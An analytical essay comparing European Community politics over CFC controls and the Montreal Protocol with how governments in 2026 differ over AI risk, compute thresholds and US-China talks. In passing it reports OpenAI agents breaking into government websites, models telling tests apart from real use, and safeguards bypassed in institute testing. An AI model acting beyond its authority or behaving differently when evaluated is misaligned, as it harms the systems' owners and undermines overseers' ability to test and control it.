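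German companies were divided over CFC controls. Falkner reports that the country's aerosol industry agreed to a schedule for reducing its CFC use before the Montreal Protocol. Hoechst, the main German CFC producer, was still criticising calls for stricter rules after governments had signed the protocol. The West German government therefore changed its position with the support of an important group of CFC users, but before the country's largest producer did.

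West Germany could not impose its view, because the ministers had to agree unanimously. A smaller body did the early work on the Community's positions. According to Haas, it consisted of the past, present and future chairs of the environment ministers' council, who each served six months. When Britain was not a member, this group could favour stricter controls, but Britain could still block them in the full council.

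Britain had held the chair in the second half of 1986, so it stayed in the smaller group until the end of June 1987. Its departure therefore cannot explain the March decision. But from July the group consisted of Belgium, Denmark and West Germany, and this change probably made it easier for the Community to accept a deeper cut in Montreal.

The March offer looks like a compromise between members. A freeze alone would not have satisfied West Germany, Denmark or the Netherlands, and Britain or France would probably have vetoed a much deeper cut. UNEP's records contain only the Community's joint position, so they do not show how each minister argued or why the reluctant ones agreed.

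### Which explanations fit the compromise of 1987

No single explanation accounts for all the Community's moves, partly because different pressures mattered at different stages. The ministers gave up the capacity cap after new forecasts made growth in CFC production look dangerous and DuPont, the largest producer, accepted a limit. Together, these two changes best explain the ministers' decision. The move from a freeze to a 20 percent cut fits pressure from West Germany and the United States better, since the main scientific findings did not change that winter.

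The step from 20 to 50 percent owed more to the negotiations. Tolba's draft had linked the two figures in April, the Würzburg meeting had narrowed the scientific dispute, and the Community knew that it could achieve much of the cut by using less CFC in sprays. Cost therefore helps to explain how large a cut the Community would accept, but not when it changed its position. Haas's theory also holds, provided it means that specialists persuaded governments of a risk and not that they had proved the cause. The weakest explanation for the 1987 change is that European governments changed their position because their own producers had.

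### The Ozone Trends Panel and DuPont's second change

The Community's policy changed again after Montreal, and much faster, so those years provide a further test. On 15 March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of scientists brought together by NASA, published its review of the ozone measurements. The Panel found a significant worldwide trend, where UNEP's scientific committee had found none two years earlier. Its findings raised serious doubts about whether the Protocol's limits were strict enough.

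Later that month DuPont announced that it would support ending CFC production. Its managers said that the growing scientific evidence had persuaded them. Falkner accepts that the report mattered, but he thinks it left DuPont a choice. The Panel had not conclusively proved that CFCs caused the loss, and it did not prescribe a policy. DuPont could have defended the Protocol as a reasonable precaution, as most of the industries that used CFCs continued to do. But it expected governments to tighten the rules, and it hoped that by supporting a phase-out it could help them plan an orderly one.

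The short interval between the two announcements is good evidence that the Panel's findings prompted DuPont's decision. But other producers had the same findings and waited, so the science alone cannot explain why DuPont acted first. Hoechst accepted an eventual phase-out only in December 1988, after a West German parliamentary commission had called for a 95 percent cut.

Even critics of the simple scientific account give research a larger role in the years after the Protocol's adoption. Falkner quotes Litfin's view that observations of unprecedented ozone losses and rapid progress with alternative technologies drove the later revisions of the treaty. *Eliminating Chlorofluorocarbons* (2003) also dates major changes in scientific understanding to those years. Scientists therefore had a stronger case for a phase-out in 1988 than for a 50 percent cut in 1987.

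### Britain's reversal and the agreement of March 1989

The Community at first moved slowly. According to Kupferberg's *Fixin' a Hole* (1994), it put the Protocol into Community law only on 14 October 1988, 13 months after governments had adopted it. Falkner writes that Britain and France continued to hold back European policy.

Britain changed its public position during 1988. Its Stratospheric Ozone Review Group published a second report, and a House of Lords committee examined how to carry out the Protocol. In early October the Observer quoted Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher in a report on Conservative plans for a "Green Bill". In March 1989 her government held an international conference in London on saving the ozone layer, to which it invited about 100 countries.

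Scientific evidence and business interests both gave Britain reasons to support stricter CFC controls. The review group reported that ozone over parts of Antarctica had fallen by more than 95 percent. ICI was investing in HFCs, the chlorine-free substitutes, and tried to convince the government that customers could switch to them early. The available dates do not show which mattered more. But Britain's reversal was incomplete. When the Community discussed a date for ending CFCs, West Germany wanted 1995 and the Commission proposed 1997, while Britain, France and Spain held out for 2000. There was no scientific reason to prefer the later date, so concern for industry probably still shaped Britain's position.

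On 2 March 1989 the ministers agreed to end the production and use of the CFCs covered by the Protocol by 2000, and to cut them by 85 percent as soon as possible. The Los Angeles Times' *W. Europeans to Ban Gases Destroying Ozone Layer* reported that they had been expected to agree only to the 85 percent cut, by the end of the century. Lord Caithness, a British environment minister, called the result "a quantum leap forward". The next day President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would also end CFCs by 2000 if safe substitutes were available.

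Falkner gives Hoechst much of the credit for this agreement, arguing that its change of strategy encouraged the West German government to press the rest of the Community. The dates support only part of this argument. Hoechst's promise in December 1988 to stop making CFCs by 1999 may have helped, but the company announced its more ambitious target of 1995 in April 1989, a month after the ministers had agreed. The December promise was itself a response to political pressure.

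Changes among the companies that used CFCs were at least as important. After Montreal, European aerosol makers hoped for a substitute that would need few changes to their factories, and CFC producers offered them CFC-22. Then companies such as Johnson Wax began to advertise sprays as "ozone friendly", and within two years of the Protocol the rest of the industry had turned to hydrocarbons. Its European federation agreed to cut CFCs in sprays by 90 percent by the end of 1990. From 1986 levels, this alone would have cut the Community's use of CFC-11 and CFC-12 by about 122 kt a year, or 47 percent, which was almost the whole of the 50 percent cut that the Protocol required eight years later.

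Once companies had shown that they could replace CFCs, stricter rules cost governments less. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta's theory depends on this kind of change, which was missing in early 1987. In 1989 UNEP's technical panel concluded that the world could cut its use of the five controlled CFCs by more than 95 percent by 2000. The producers' explanation also works much better here than it did for Montreal, because ministers could now plan around substitutes that companies had promised to sell.

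### The reversal of roles over substitutes

By June 1990, when governments met in London to strengthen the Protocol, the Community wanted to end CFCs in 1997. The United States and Japan preferred 2000, and governments settled on that date. The Community adopted the 1997 deadline for itself in 1991, and at the end of 1992 it brought the date forward to the end of 1994. Oberthür (1999), in *The EU as an International Actor*, describes the Community as moving from laggard in the mid-1980s to "partial leader" in the 1990s. He finds that it led most consistently on subjects where it already had European legislation. In 1985 its negotiators had also based their international proposals on the Community's existing rules, which were weak at the time.

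A new dispute arose over hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), a group of CFC substitutes that includes CFC-22. They do roughly 5 to 25 percent as much damage to ozone as CFCs, according to Kupferberg. Companies wanted to sell them for long enough to recover the cost of new factories. In early 1989 the Community was even more determined than the United States to keep them available.

Four years later the Community wanted stricter controls than the United States did. In November 1992 governments agreed to phase out HCFCs by 2030, after American companies and makers of cooling equipment had lobbied for a late date. The American delegation had argued that large buildings would need HCFCs for air conditioning until then. In June 1993 the European Commission proposed ending their use within the Community by 2014, although producers could have continued to export them.

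Falkner attributes the split largely to the companies' different choices. DuPont, Atochem and Montedison expanded their production of HCFCs while developing HFCs. ICI put more of its effort into HFCs and added no new HCFC capacity, so it had less to lose from an early ban. Greenpeace promoted hydrocarbon refrigerators in Germany, where they had 90 percent of the household market by 1996. Safety rules effectively kept them out of the United States. These differences made an early end to HCFCs cheaper in much of Europe than in America.

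France is the clearest test of whether commercial interests shaped governments' positions. It belonged to the same Community as Britain and Germany and had the same scientific reports, but it sided with the United States on the late date for air conditioning. In March 1993 press reports blamed France for holding up the Community's plan for HCFCs. Atochem, in which the French state had a large financial stake, had invested heavily in HCFCs.

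## How governments differ over AI risk in 2026

In 2026 governments disagree about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). A few companies, most of them American or Chinese, make AI models that can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Governments worry that people could use these models to make biological weapons or attack power grids, and that the models might act in ways their makers cannot control. The European Union has binding rules aimed at these severe risks. Most of China's binding rules on AI deal with other matters. The United States relies on a voluntary accord with companies, while some of its states pass laws. Britain tests models but has no law on them.

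### What scientists agree on and dispute

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and more than 100 other experts published in February, is the closest thing to a shared account of the evidence. The experts consider it established that models have improved quickly, especially in mathematics, coding and working independently, though a model that solves very hard problems may still fail at simple ones. Criminals already use AI in cyberattacks. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon. Testing has also become less reliable because some models can distinguish a test from real use.

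The experts disagree about how fast models will improve by 2030, how many jobs they will replace, and whether AI will help attackers or defenders more in cybersecurity. They disagree most about loss of control over AI. Some think it implausible, while others think it likely enough to justify preparing now. Bengio and his colleagues judged that existing models lacked the necessary abilities but were improving in relevant areas.

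Evidence on control has accumulated since. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reports that agents (models that act online by themselves) belonging to the American company OpenAI broke into an Australian government portal and several American government pages. Similar reports about other laboratories followed. These incidents show that agents can do serious things their developers did not intend, but not that people could lose control of AI permanently, which is what the experts dispute.

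Bengio and his colleagues describe governments as facing an "evidence dilemma". Rules made early may turn out to be useless or harmful, but waiting for better evidence leaves people exposed. Their report does not recommend a policy. More than 30 countries and international organisations backed it, including Britain, China and the European Union. Bengio told *TIME* that the United States had declined to back it. Governments that back the report do not commit to every finding, so their support shows a willingness to discuss the risks more than agreement about them.

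### The United States

President Donald Trump accepts that AI carries risks, and his objection to regulating it is mainly about cost. At a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, China, on 19 November, he called AI "almost completely good" but said it had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. In the same speech, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026). He later told Fox News that he was open to "reasonable" rules, but not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value" (Frudd, *Bessent*, 2026).

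Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the AI talks with China, defends the same policy on security grounds. He told CNBC on 20 November that any AI-based attack came from Chinese models, and that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay ahead. On that view, a rule that slows American companies makes the country less safe. But the break-ins by OpenAI's agents contradict his claim about where attacks come from, unless he meant only deliberate ones. A lead over China also does little to protect against failures in American models.

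On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. In *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, the Associated Press (2026) described it as an agreement to "self-police". The accord is voluntary, so a company would not break the law by ignoring it.

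The US federal government relies on promises to manage the risks of the country's leading AI models, but it has been much readier to impose binding rules on companies to protect the country's lead over China. On 16 November the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced AI chips in foreign data centres. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. China may still buy Nvidia's H200 chip under licence, though Bessent said it had ordered few.

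Some states have gone further. California's law on the most capable models, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The largest must publish how they assess catastrophic risks, which the law defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage in a single incident. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is small for companies of this size, so the law relies more on publicity than on fines. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 (WXXI News, 2026, *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce*). In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

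Some developers have asked for more regulation than the president wants. OpenAI called for mandatory national rules on 9 September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). Three days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to admitting outside evaluators, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry did not need to slow down, ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

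An AI developer can want rules for commercial reasons as well as for safety. A national law would bind its competitors and might replace differing state laws. A pledge that a company makes alone is somewhat better evidence of concern about safety, because the company bears the cost even if no one else follows.

Members of Congress disagree too. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, wants to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In June Senator Mark Kelly introduced two narrower bills to preserve human judgement and accountability in the armed forces, but neither has passed.

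### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. It places stricter duties on models with "systemic risk", meaning risks that come from a model's advanced capabilities and could spread widely through society. Examples in the Act's preamble include help with making weapons, cyberattacks, models that copy themselves, and problems in keeping a model aligned with what people intend. The law covers "reasonably foreseeable" harm as well as harm that has already happened, so the Commission can act before harm occurs.

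The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer of such a model must test it, including by trying to make it misbehave, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The amount of computing is a rough measure of danger, because better training methods can produce a more capable model with fewer operations. However, regulators can check it before a model has harmed anyone.

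The EU has moved more slowly on a different set of risks. The "high-risk" duties in the same Act apply to AI used for purposes such as hiring, lending and medical devices. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that a change that took effect on 27 July postponed some of these duties by 16 months, from August 2026 to December 2027, and others by a year, from August 2027 to August 2028. The same change added bans, from December 2026, on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material. The postponement gives European companies that use AI more time to comply, but leaves the duties on the most capable models in place.

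This pattern arises partly because Europe has many companies that use AI and few that build the most capable models, so most of the cost of the systemic-risk rules falls on foreign developers that sell there. Governments with their own developers were less enthusiastic about the rules. In November 2023, during negotiations on the Act, France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct for general-purpose models instead of binding duties. France had Mistral and Germany had Aleph Alpha, two young companies that hoped to compete with American developers. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Mistral, Airbus and the chip-equipment maker ASML, asked the Commission to suspend the Act's main duties for two years.

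American developers were also divided. In 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, arguing that the code went beyond the law, though the company must still obey the Act.

### Britain

British officials know a great deal about the risks of AI but have imposed very few binding rules. The government's AI Security Institute tests the most capable models, often before release, with their developers' agreement. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the Institute said it had found ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested, although the best safeguards had become much harder to defeat. Developers can learn from these results, but no British law requires them to submit a model for testing or to delay a release if the Institute finds a serious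 problem.

The governing Labour Party's 2024 election manifesto proposed "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". But the UK Government's *Artificial intelligence update* (2026), published on 7 September, listed no bill on such models. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law and a single regulator in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026). The dispute in Britain is therefore mainly about whether voluntary access to models is enough, rather than whether severe risks exist.

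Ministers have economic reasons to avoid a quarrel with American companies. When Trump visited Britain in September 2025, American technology firms announced about £31 billion of investment there. Britain also hosts Google DeepMind, a leading AI laboratory owned by an American company. A strict law might put some of this investment at risk. It might also lead developers to withdraw the early access that the Institute's work depends on, though a law could make access compulsory for any company that wanted to sell in Britain.

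### China

China's leaders speak more readily than Trump about international rules. When President Xi Jinping met him in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). At a conference in Shanghai in July, Xi warned that unequal access to AI could create "new historical injustices" and said that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country". He offered to help developing countries build their own capabilities and promoted open-source AI, which anyone can download and adapt.

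Most of China's binding rules concern what AI services tell or show the public. Since August 2023 companies have had to keep the output of chatbots and similar services in line with "core socialist values". If a service could influence public opinion, the company must also put it through a security assessment and register its algorithms. Since September 2025 companies have also had to label AI-generated material. New rules on services that imitate human companions took effect in July 2026. *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* (South China Morning Post, 2026) reported that the two companies would switch off some products in response. These rules show that Beijing can make its companies change a product quickly, but they were not written mainly to prevent catastrophes.

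China's official guidance covers severe risks but is not legally binding. The *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* (2025), which a national standards committee helped to produce, addresses loss of control and the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The government had planned a general AI law but left it out of its 2025 legislative programme, even though Chinese legal scholars had published their own drafts. Open disagreement with Xi's policy is rare, so the law's omission is one of the few visible signs that officials have not settled how much to regulate.

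China's government also wants people to use AI as widely as possible. In August 2025 it set a target of more than 70 percent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027. Its calls for cooperation fit its commercial position as well as its stated concern about safety. China has less access to advanced chips than the United States, so it benefits from an international order that discourages export controls, and widely shared Chinese models would give it influence abroad. Open-source release makes AI cheaper for poorer countries but harder to control, because a developer cannot recall a model that others have copied.

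### The talks between the United States and China

The US and Chinese governments held their first AI dialogue in September, during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng chaired it. On 25 September the White House announced a continuing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for the governments to tell each other about AI incidents. China's State Council confirmed both the next day in almost the same words. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two texts together. The most obvious difference is that the American text uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese text uses "AI".

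Bessent described the aims more fully on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he wanted to prevent misunderstandings between the two countries and expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He also warned that their interests would not always coincide. The next session was due on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, an article from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網.

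The incident channel is the most practical result so far, but in mid-November the governments had yet to decide what counts as an incident, how quickly to report it and whether to include failures that a company had already contained. A government can also share only the incidents it knows about. The American accord does not legally require developers to report incidents to the federal government, and under California's reporting law the information goes to state officials.

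Holding the talks within trade negotiations gives them regular meetings and senior officials, but also exposes them to trade disputes. In November, the talks continued despite one such dispute. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the new American chip restrictions. Xi and Trump still discussed AI three days after the Commerce Department issued the restrictions.

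Bessent said on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". He also said that competition between the countries would not affect the agreement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua's report of the meeting mentions human control of AI in general but no military agreement, and VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included one. In November 2024, by contrast, Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published that commitment.

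Bessent's wording can also be read in several ways. A person could be "involved" by approving each strike, by being able to stop one, or merely by choosing in advance which kinds of target a machine may attack. The word "major" might exclude a small drone attack that leads to a larger conflict. Both armed forces have reasons to prefer a loose reading. In September the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American policy institute, told VOA that China's military wanted AI so it could decide and act faster than its opponents. He thought commanders under pressure might come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments defined which decisions people had to make. By 28 November neither government had explained how it would apply or monitor the understanding,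 according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

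## What the CFC dispute suggests about disagreement over AI

The CFC talks are more useful for predicting how governments bargain than for proving that they can restrain a profitable technology, although advocates of an international agreement on AI often cite the Montreal Protocol as such proof. Some of the specific predictions drawn from the talks hold up well for AI, but others fail or have not yet had a fair test.

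### Who cites Montreal and who objects

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes concentrating the most advanced AI research in a single international body and banning it elsewhere. It cites the world's move from CFCs to safer HFCs under the Montreal Protocol as a precedent. In *The Architecture of the Threshold*, Baxter wants a treaty modelled on the Protocol to cap the size of training runs, the computing jobs in which developers build their models.

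Scher (2025) makes a more modest comparison in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence. He lists the Montreal Protocol beside several arms-control treaties to show that governments have restricted technologies before, then gives reasons why AI would be harder to restrict.

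Only 24 countries signed the Protocol in Montreal, and most of the world joined later. Some popular accounts make it look easier to copy than it was. *The Crisis That United Humanity*, an episode of the podcast Your Undivided Attention, draws lessons for AI from the Protocol, and its description says that representatives of 198 nations came together in Montreal to sign. The real sequence is more encouraging for AI in one respect, because it shows that an agreement can start small, but the small group has to include the main producers. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman, 2026) cites a 2024 United Nations count which found that only the seven members of the G7, which does not include China, belonged to all seven of the most important AI initiatives.

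Scholars who design AI agreements mostly turn to precedents other than the ozone treaties. In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti and Wasil (2023) borrow from the treaties on nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons. The American policy institute RAND compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, however, Finke (2026) examines the ozone treaties alongside seven other agreements and borrows part of the Vienna Convention's design.

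Critics mainly object that ozone depletion was too easy a problem to compare with AI. In an exchange on Dlal's page on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant called it "an exceptionally easy problem to solve" and a misleading guide to AI. The reply was that AI, like CFC production, is dominated by a handful of companies.

Grundmann gives this complaint a theoretical basis, though he was writing about climate change. He distinguishes "tame" problems, which have a clear solution and a recognisable end, from "wicked" ones, where people dispute even what would count as success. He considers ozone a tame problem because governments could either regulate the chemicals or not, and would know they had succeeded when atmospheric chlorine fell back to its old level. He considers climate change wicked, so he wants people to abandon "loose talk" about learning from Montreal.

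AI fits his description of a wicked problem at least as well as the climate does, because governments disagree about which harms matter and could not measure whether they had dealt with all of them. His warning is a strong argument against copying the treaty, but a weaker one against comparing how governments bargained, since states protect their industries whether a problem is tame or wicked.

### Governments favour rules they already meet

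In 1985 the Toronto Group proposed bans on CFCs in aerosol sprays, which most of its members already had, and the Community proposed a cap on production capacity that it already met. If AI follows the same pattern, governments can be expected to prefer rules that cost their own companies little.

The EU is a weaker counterexample than it looks. It passed a demanding AI law before its companies complied with it, but it has postponed the duties that affect thousands of European companies and kept those that fall mostly on foreign developers. France and Germany, which had young AI companies of their own, also resisted binding duties on general-purpose models.

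The United States also fits this pattern, at least on safety. Its national accord with developers is voluntary, and even California's binding law mainly requires developers to publish their safety practices and report incidents. Finke notes that leading companies already have safety policies.

American export controls fit the pattern less well, because they cost Nvidia sales in China. The American government is evidently willing to impose costs on its own industry to stay ahead of a rival, though it has so far avoided doing so to make AI safer.

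The CFC talks also show a limit to the prediction. In December 1986 the United States proposed cuts of up to 95 percent, which its own refrigerator and electronics makers were far from meeting. Governments' existing rules are therefore a better guide to their opening offers than to what they will eventually accept. A more generous explanation for the pattern is that governments adopt rules they believe in and then recommend them to others. Both explanations predict the same opening offers, but they differ on what happens when a rule starts to hurt companies at home. The EU's postponement favours the less generous explanation.

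### A shared assessment narrows the argument without settling it

After the Würzburg comparison of 1987, governments could see roughly how much ozone each set of controls would save, and their argument shifted towards how far to cut CFCs.

AI has a shared assessment, the *International AI Safety Report*, but nothing like this comparison, because nobody can use a model to calculate how much harm a proposed rule would prevent. Britain, China and the EU all backed the report, yet their rules remain very different, which supports the prediction that a shared assessment does not settle the argument. There is much less evidence that the report has narrowed the argument, and the United States did not back it.

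Many writers conclude that controls on AI must wait for stronger agreement among scientists. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists "clear scientific consensus on risks" among the conditions that made the Montreal Protocol work. Chesterman contrasts the swift action on ozone with AI, which he calls a fast-moving challenge "with no consensus".

The history does not support such a strict condition. Governments adopted the Protocol while the cause of the Antarctic ozone hole was still in dispute. Pielke points out in *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg* that Congress and federal officials in the United States began to act on CFCs in the 1970s, and that the science then became less certain as researchers found more complications. In 1982 the National Academy of Sciences suggested that the threat might be smaller than it had seemed, and some members of Congress used its report to argue against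 regulation. Pielke thinks the American policy survived because it had started with sprays, where substitutes made the policy worthwhile even if the danger proved small.

Charles Sabel and David Victor base a theory of regulation on this history in their book *Fixing the Climate*. According to the International Science Council, they argue that Montreal began with a "thin" consensus, with negotiators agreeing on little about the risk. The treaty then worked by experiment. Governments set targets, left chemical companies and local regulators to find out how to meet them, monitored progress and revised the targets as they learned. On this view, uncertainty was a reason to design a treaty that governments could revise, rather than to wait.

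Governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol with only a thin consensus on the size and urgency of the danger. It let each country choose which uses of CFCs to cut, and it required governments to reassess the controls at least every four years. But negotiators did know which chemicals were under suspicion, how those chemicals might destroy ozone and how to count them. In AI, experts disagree about whether the most serious danger, a permanent loss of control, is even plausible.

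In *We Need Political, Not Technological, Innovation*, Battistoni is uneasy that Sabel and Victor rely so heavily on Montreal, and asks why its lessons have done so little for the climate in three decades. The same question applies to AI. A possible answer is that experiments work only when governments can correct their mistakes. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions*, which compares climate and AI, lists scarce early information, repeated change and the possibility of extreme harm as typical features of new technologies. The first two favour rules that governments revise as they learn, but the third makes learning from failure dangerous.

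A shock can also prompt governments to act when an assessment has not. Jehn (2026) describes the ozone hole as a dramatic event that created urgency, and Chesterman argues that major changes in international institutions require a crisis. The break-ins by OpenAI's agents in 2026 are the nearest equivalent in AI so far. Within months the United States had a voluntary accord with its companies and a channel to China for reporting incidents, but no binding federal limits on advanced models.

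### Limits on computing power and rules on uses

Governments in the CFC talks disagreed over whether to restrict products, factories, production or national use. They could choose among these options because a tonne of CFC-11 was easy to define and did the same damage whoever made it. Computing power is the closest thing to a countable quantity in AI. Developers train models on specialised chips, and the number of operations a training run uses is a rough guide to how capable the model will be.

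Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose limits on the number of operations, with inspectors tracking chips and checking what they do. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) would let companies trade allowances for operations, mainly to make AI more efficient. Each of the measures in the CFC talks has a rough counterpart:

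| CFC measure | Nearest AI counterpart | Main difficulty with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on factory capacity | Cap on a country's advanced chips | The same chips do harmless and dangerous work |
| Limit on production | Limit on the operations used to train a model | Better methods achieve the same result with fewer operations |
| Limit on adjusted production | Limit on the computing a country's companies own or rent | Companies can rent chips in other countries |
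| Ban on CFC sprays | Ban on particular uses of AI | Users are numerous, and models are easy to copy |

A chip is more like a CFC factory than a tonne of CFC, because its owner can use it for years and for many purposes. Inspectors who count chips therefore measure what a country could do, which is what the Community's capacity cap limited. To find out what the country is doing, they also have to see how it uses the chips, which is much more intrusive than reading a chemical company's sales figures.

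The second difficulty in the table is the most serious. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that better methods reduce the computing needed for a given ability by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If the factor is *g*, the time it takes for the requirement to fall to a tenth is:

t = ln(10) / ln(g)

California's threshold is ten times the EU's. If the training compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 a year, a model that only just reaches California's threshold today could have an equally capable successor below both thresholds in about two years and one month. At a factor of 60 a year, this would take about seven months. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) makes the same objection to fixed thresholds, citing DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose efficient training methods attracted wide attention in early 2025.

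Research on substitutes made the Montreal limits easier to meet, but research on AI methods would make a limit on computing easier to evade. Barnett and Scher accept this and want governments to restrict some AI research as well, although the Montreal Protocol had no similar restriction. Scher admits that verifying such a ban looks hard and calls this one of the weak points of his plan.

Rules on uses have a different weakness, which is that regulators have to watch everyone who has a copy of a model. According to Barnett, a leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. CFC users were also too scattered to police, but the case for regulating producers is stronger in AI because anyone who has a model's files can copy them, while every tonne of CFCs had to be made in a factory.

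The CFC dispute suggests that governments will choose among these measures according to what their countries make, and the evidence so far mostly supports this. China and Britain host leading developers and have few or no binding rules on how companies train advanced models. The EU, which has few such developers, imposes extra duties on models trained with computing power above a set threshold.

The same reasoning suggests that the United States and China might disagree over how to cap AI computing. Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Limiting each country to the chips it already had would preserve that lead, much as the Community's cap would have protected existing CFC producers. Setting the same upper limit for every training run would allow China to catch up to that limit. The United States would therefore probably prefer the first kind of cap and China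 the second. This is a prediction, because the two governments' talks have so far dealt with incidents, testing and military decisions rather than caps.

### Agreement becomes easier when a leading firm wants common rules

DuPont's support for international limits in September 1986 ended the CFC industry's united opposition, and governments adopted the Protocol a year later. More than one AI company is in DuPont's position, since both OpenAI and Anthropic have called for common rules or coordination. Finke reports that at the World Economic Forum in 2026, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both favoured a slower pace but doubted that an international agreement was feasible.

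Chesterman is sceptical when technology companies say they support regulation. He argues that they increasingly accept it in theory while opposing any specific proposal. DuPont likewise supported limits in general before it accepted specific cuts, but even its vague support was useful.

DuPont also had reasons to change that AI developers mostly lack. It expected strict American rules if the talks failed, while AI developers face a president who opposes strict regulation. CFCs were a very small part of DuPont's business, but OpenAI and Anthropic sell little besides AI. Competition may also leave a developer that sincerely wants common rules unable to slow down alone. *The Tragedy of Productivity* traces how competition for money turned OpenAI from a non-profit into a company without limits on fundraising.

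Support from leading firms has not yet produced binding federal rules in the United States. This counts against a strong version of the prediction, that governments follow once the largest company asks for rules. It counts less against the weaker version, because OpenAI made its appeal only a few months ago and other large developers still disagree.

### Access to markets can move reluctant states

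American bills to restrict imports probably helped to change the Community's position in 1987, and the Protocol then banned trade in CFCs with countries that did not join. The obvious equivalent in AI is access to advanced chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that states would join a system of controls to keep buying these chips, whether or not they agreed with it at first. The companies that make the chips and the equipment to produce them are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

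This gives the United States and its allies more power over most countries than any CFC producer had, because a country could build a CFC plant far more easily than an advanced chip factory. It works less well on China, the country that matters most. Washington already restricts China's access to advanced chips, so it cannot threaten to cut off chips that China does not have. It could offer to relax the restrictions if China joined an agreement, but that would strengthen its main rival. The restrictions also encourage smuggling, domestic chip production and methods that need less computing. A CFC trade ban gave outsiders similar reasons to build their own plants, but CFCs were worth far less.

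The threat of losing a market can also weaken rules. *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) reports that the Trump administration put heavy pressure on the EU to loosen its AI Act, and that commentators attributed the Commission's decision to revise the Act to this pressure. European companies had also asked for a delay, so American pressure was probably only part of the reason. Threatened US trade restrictions helped to produce the Montreal Protocol in 1987, when the United States wanted stricter international rules, but in 2026 it has the most market power over AI and wants looser ones.

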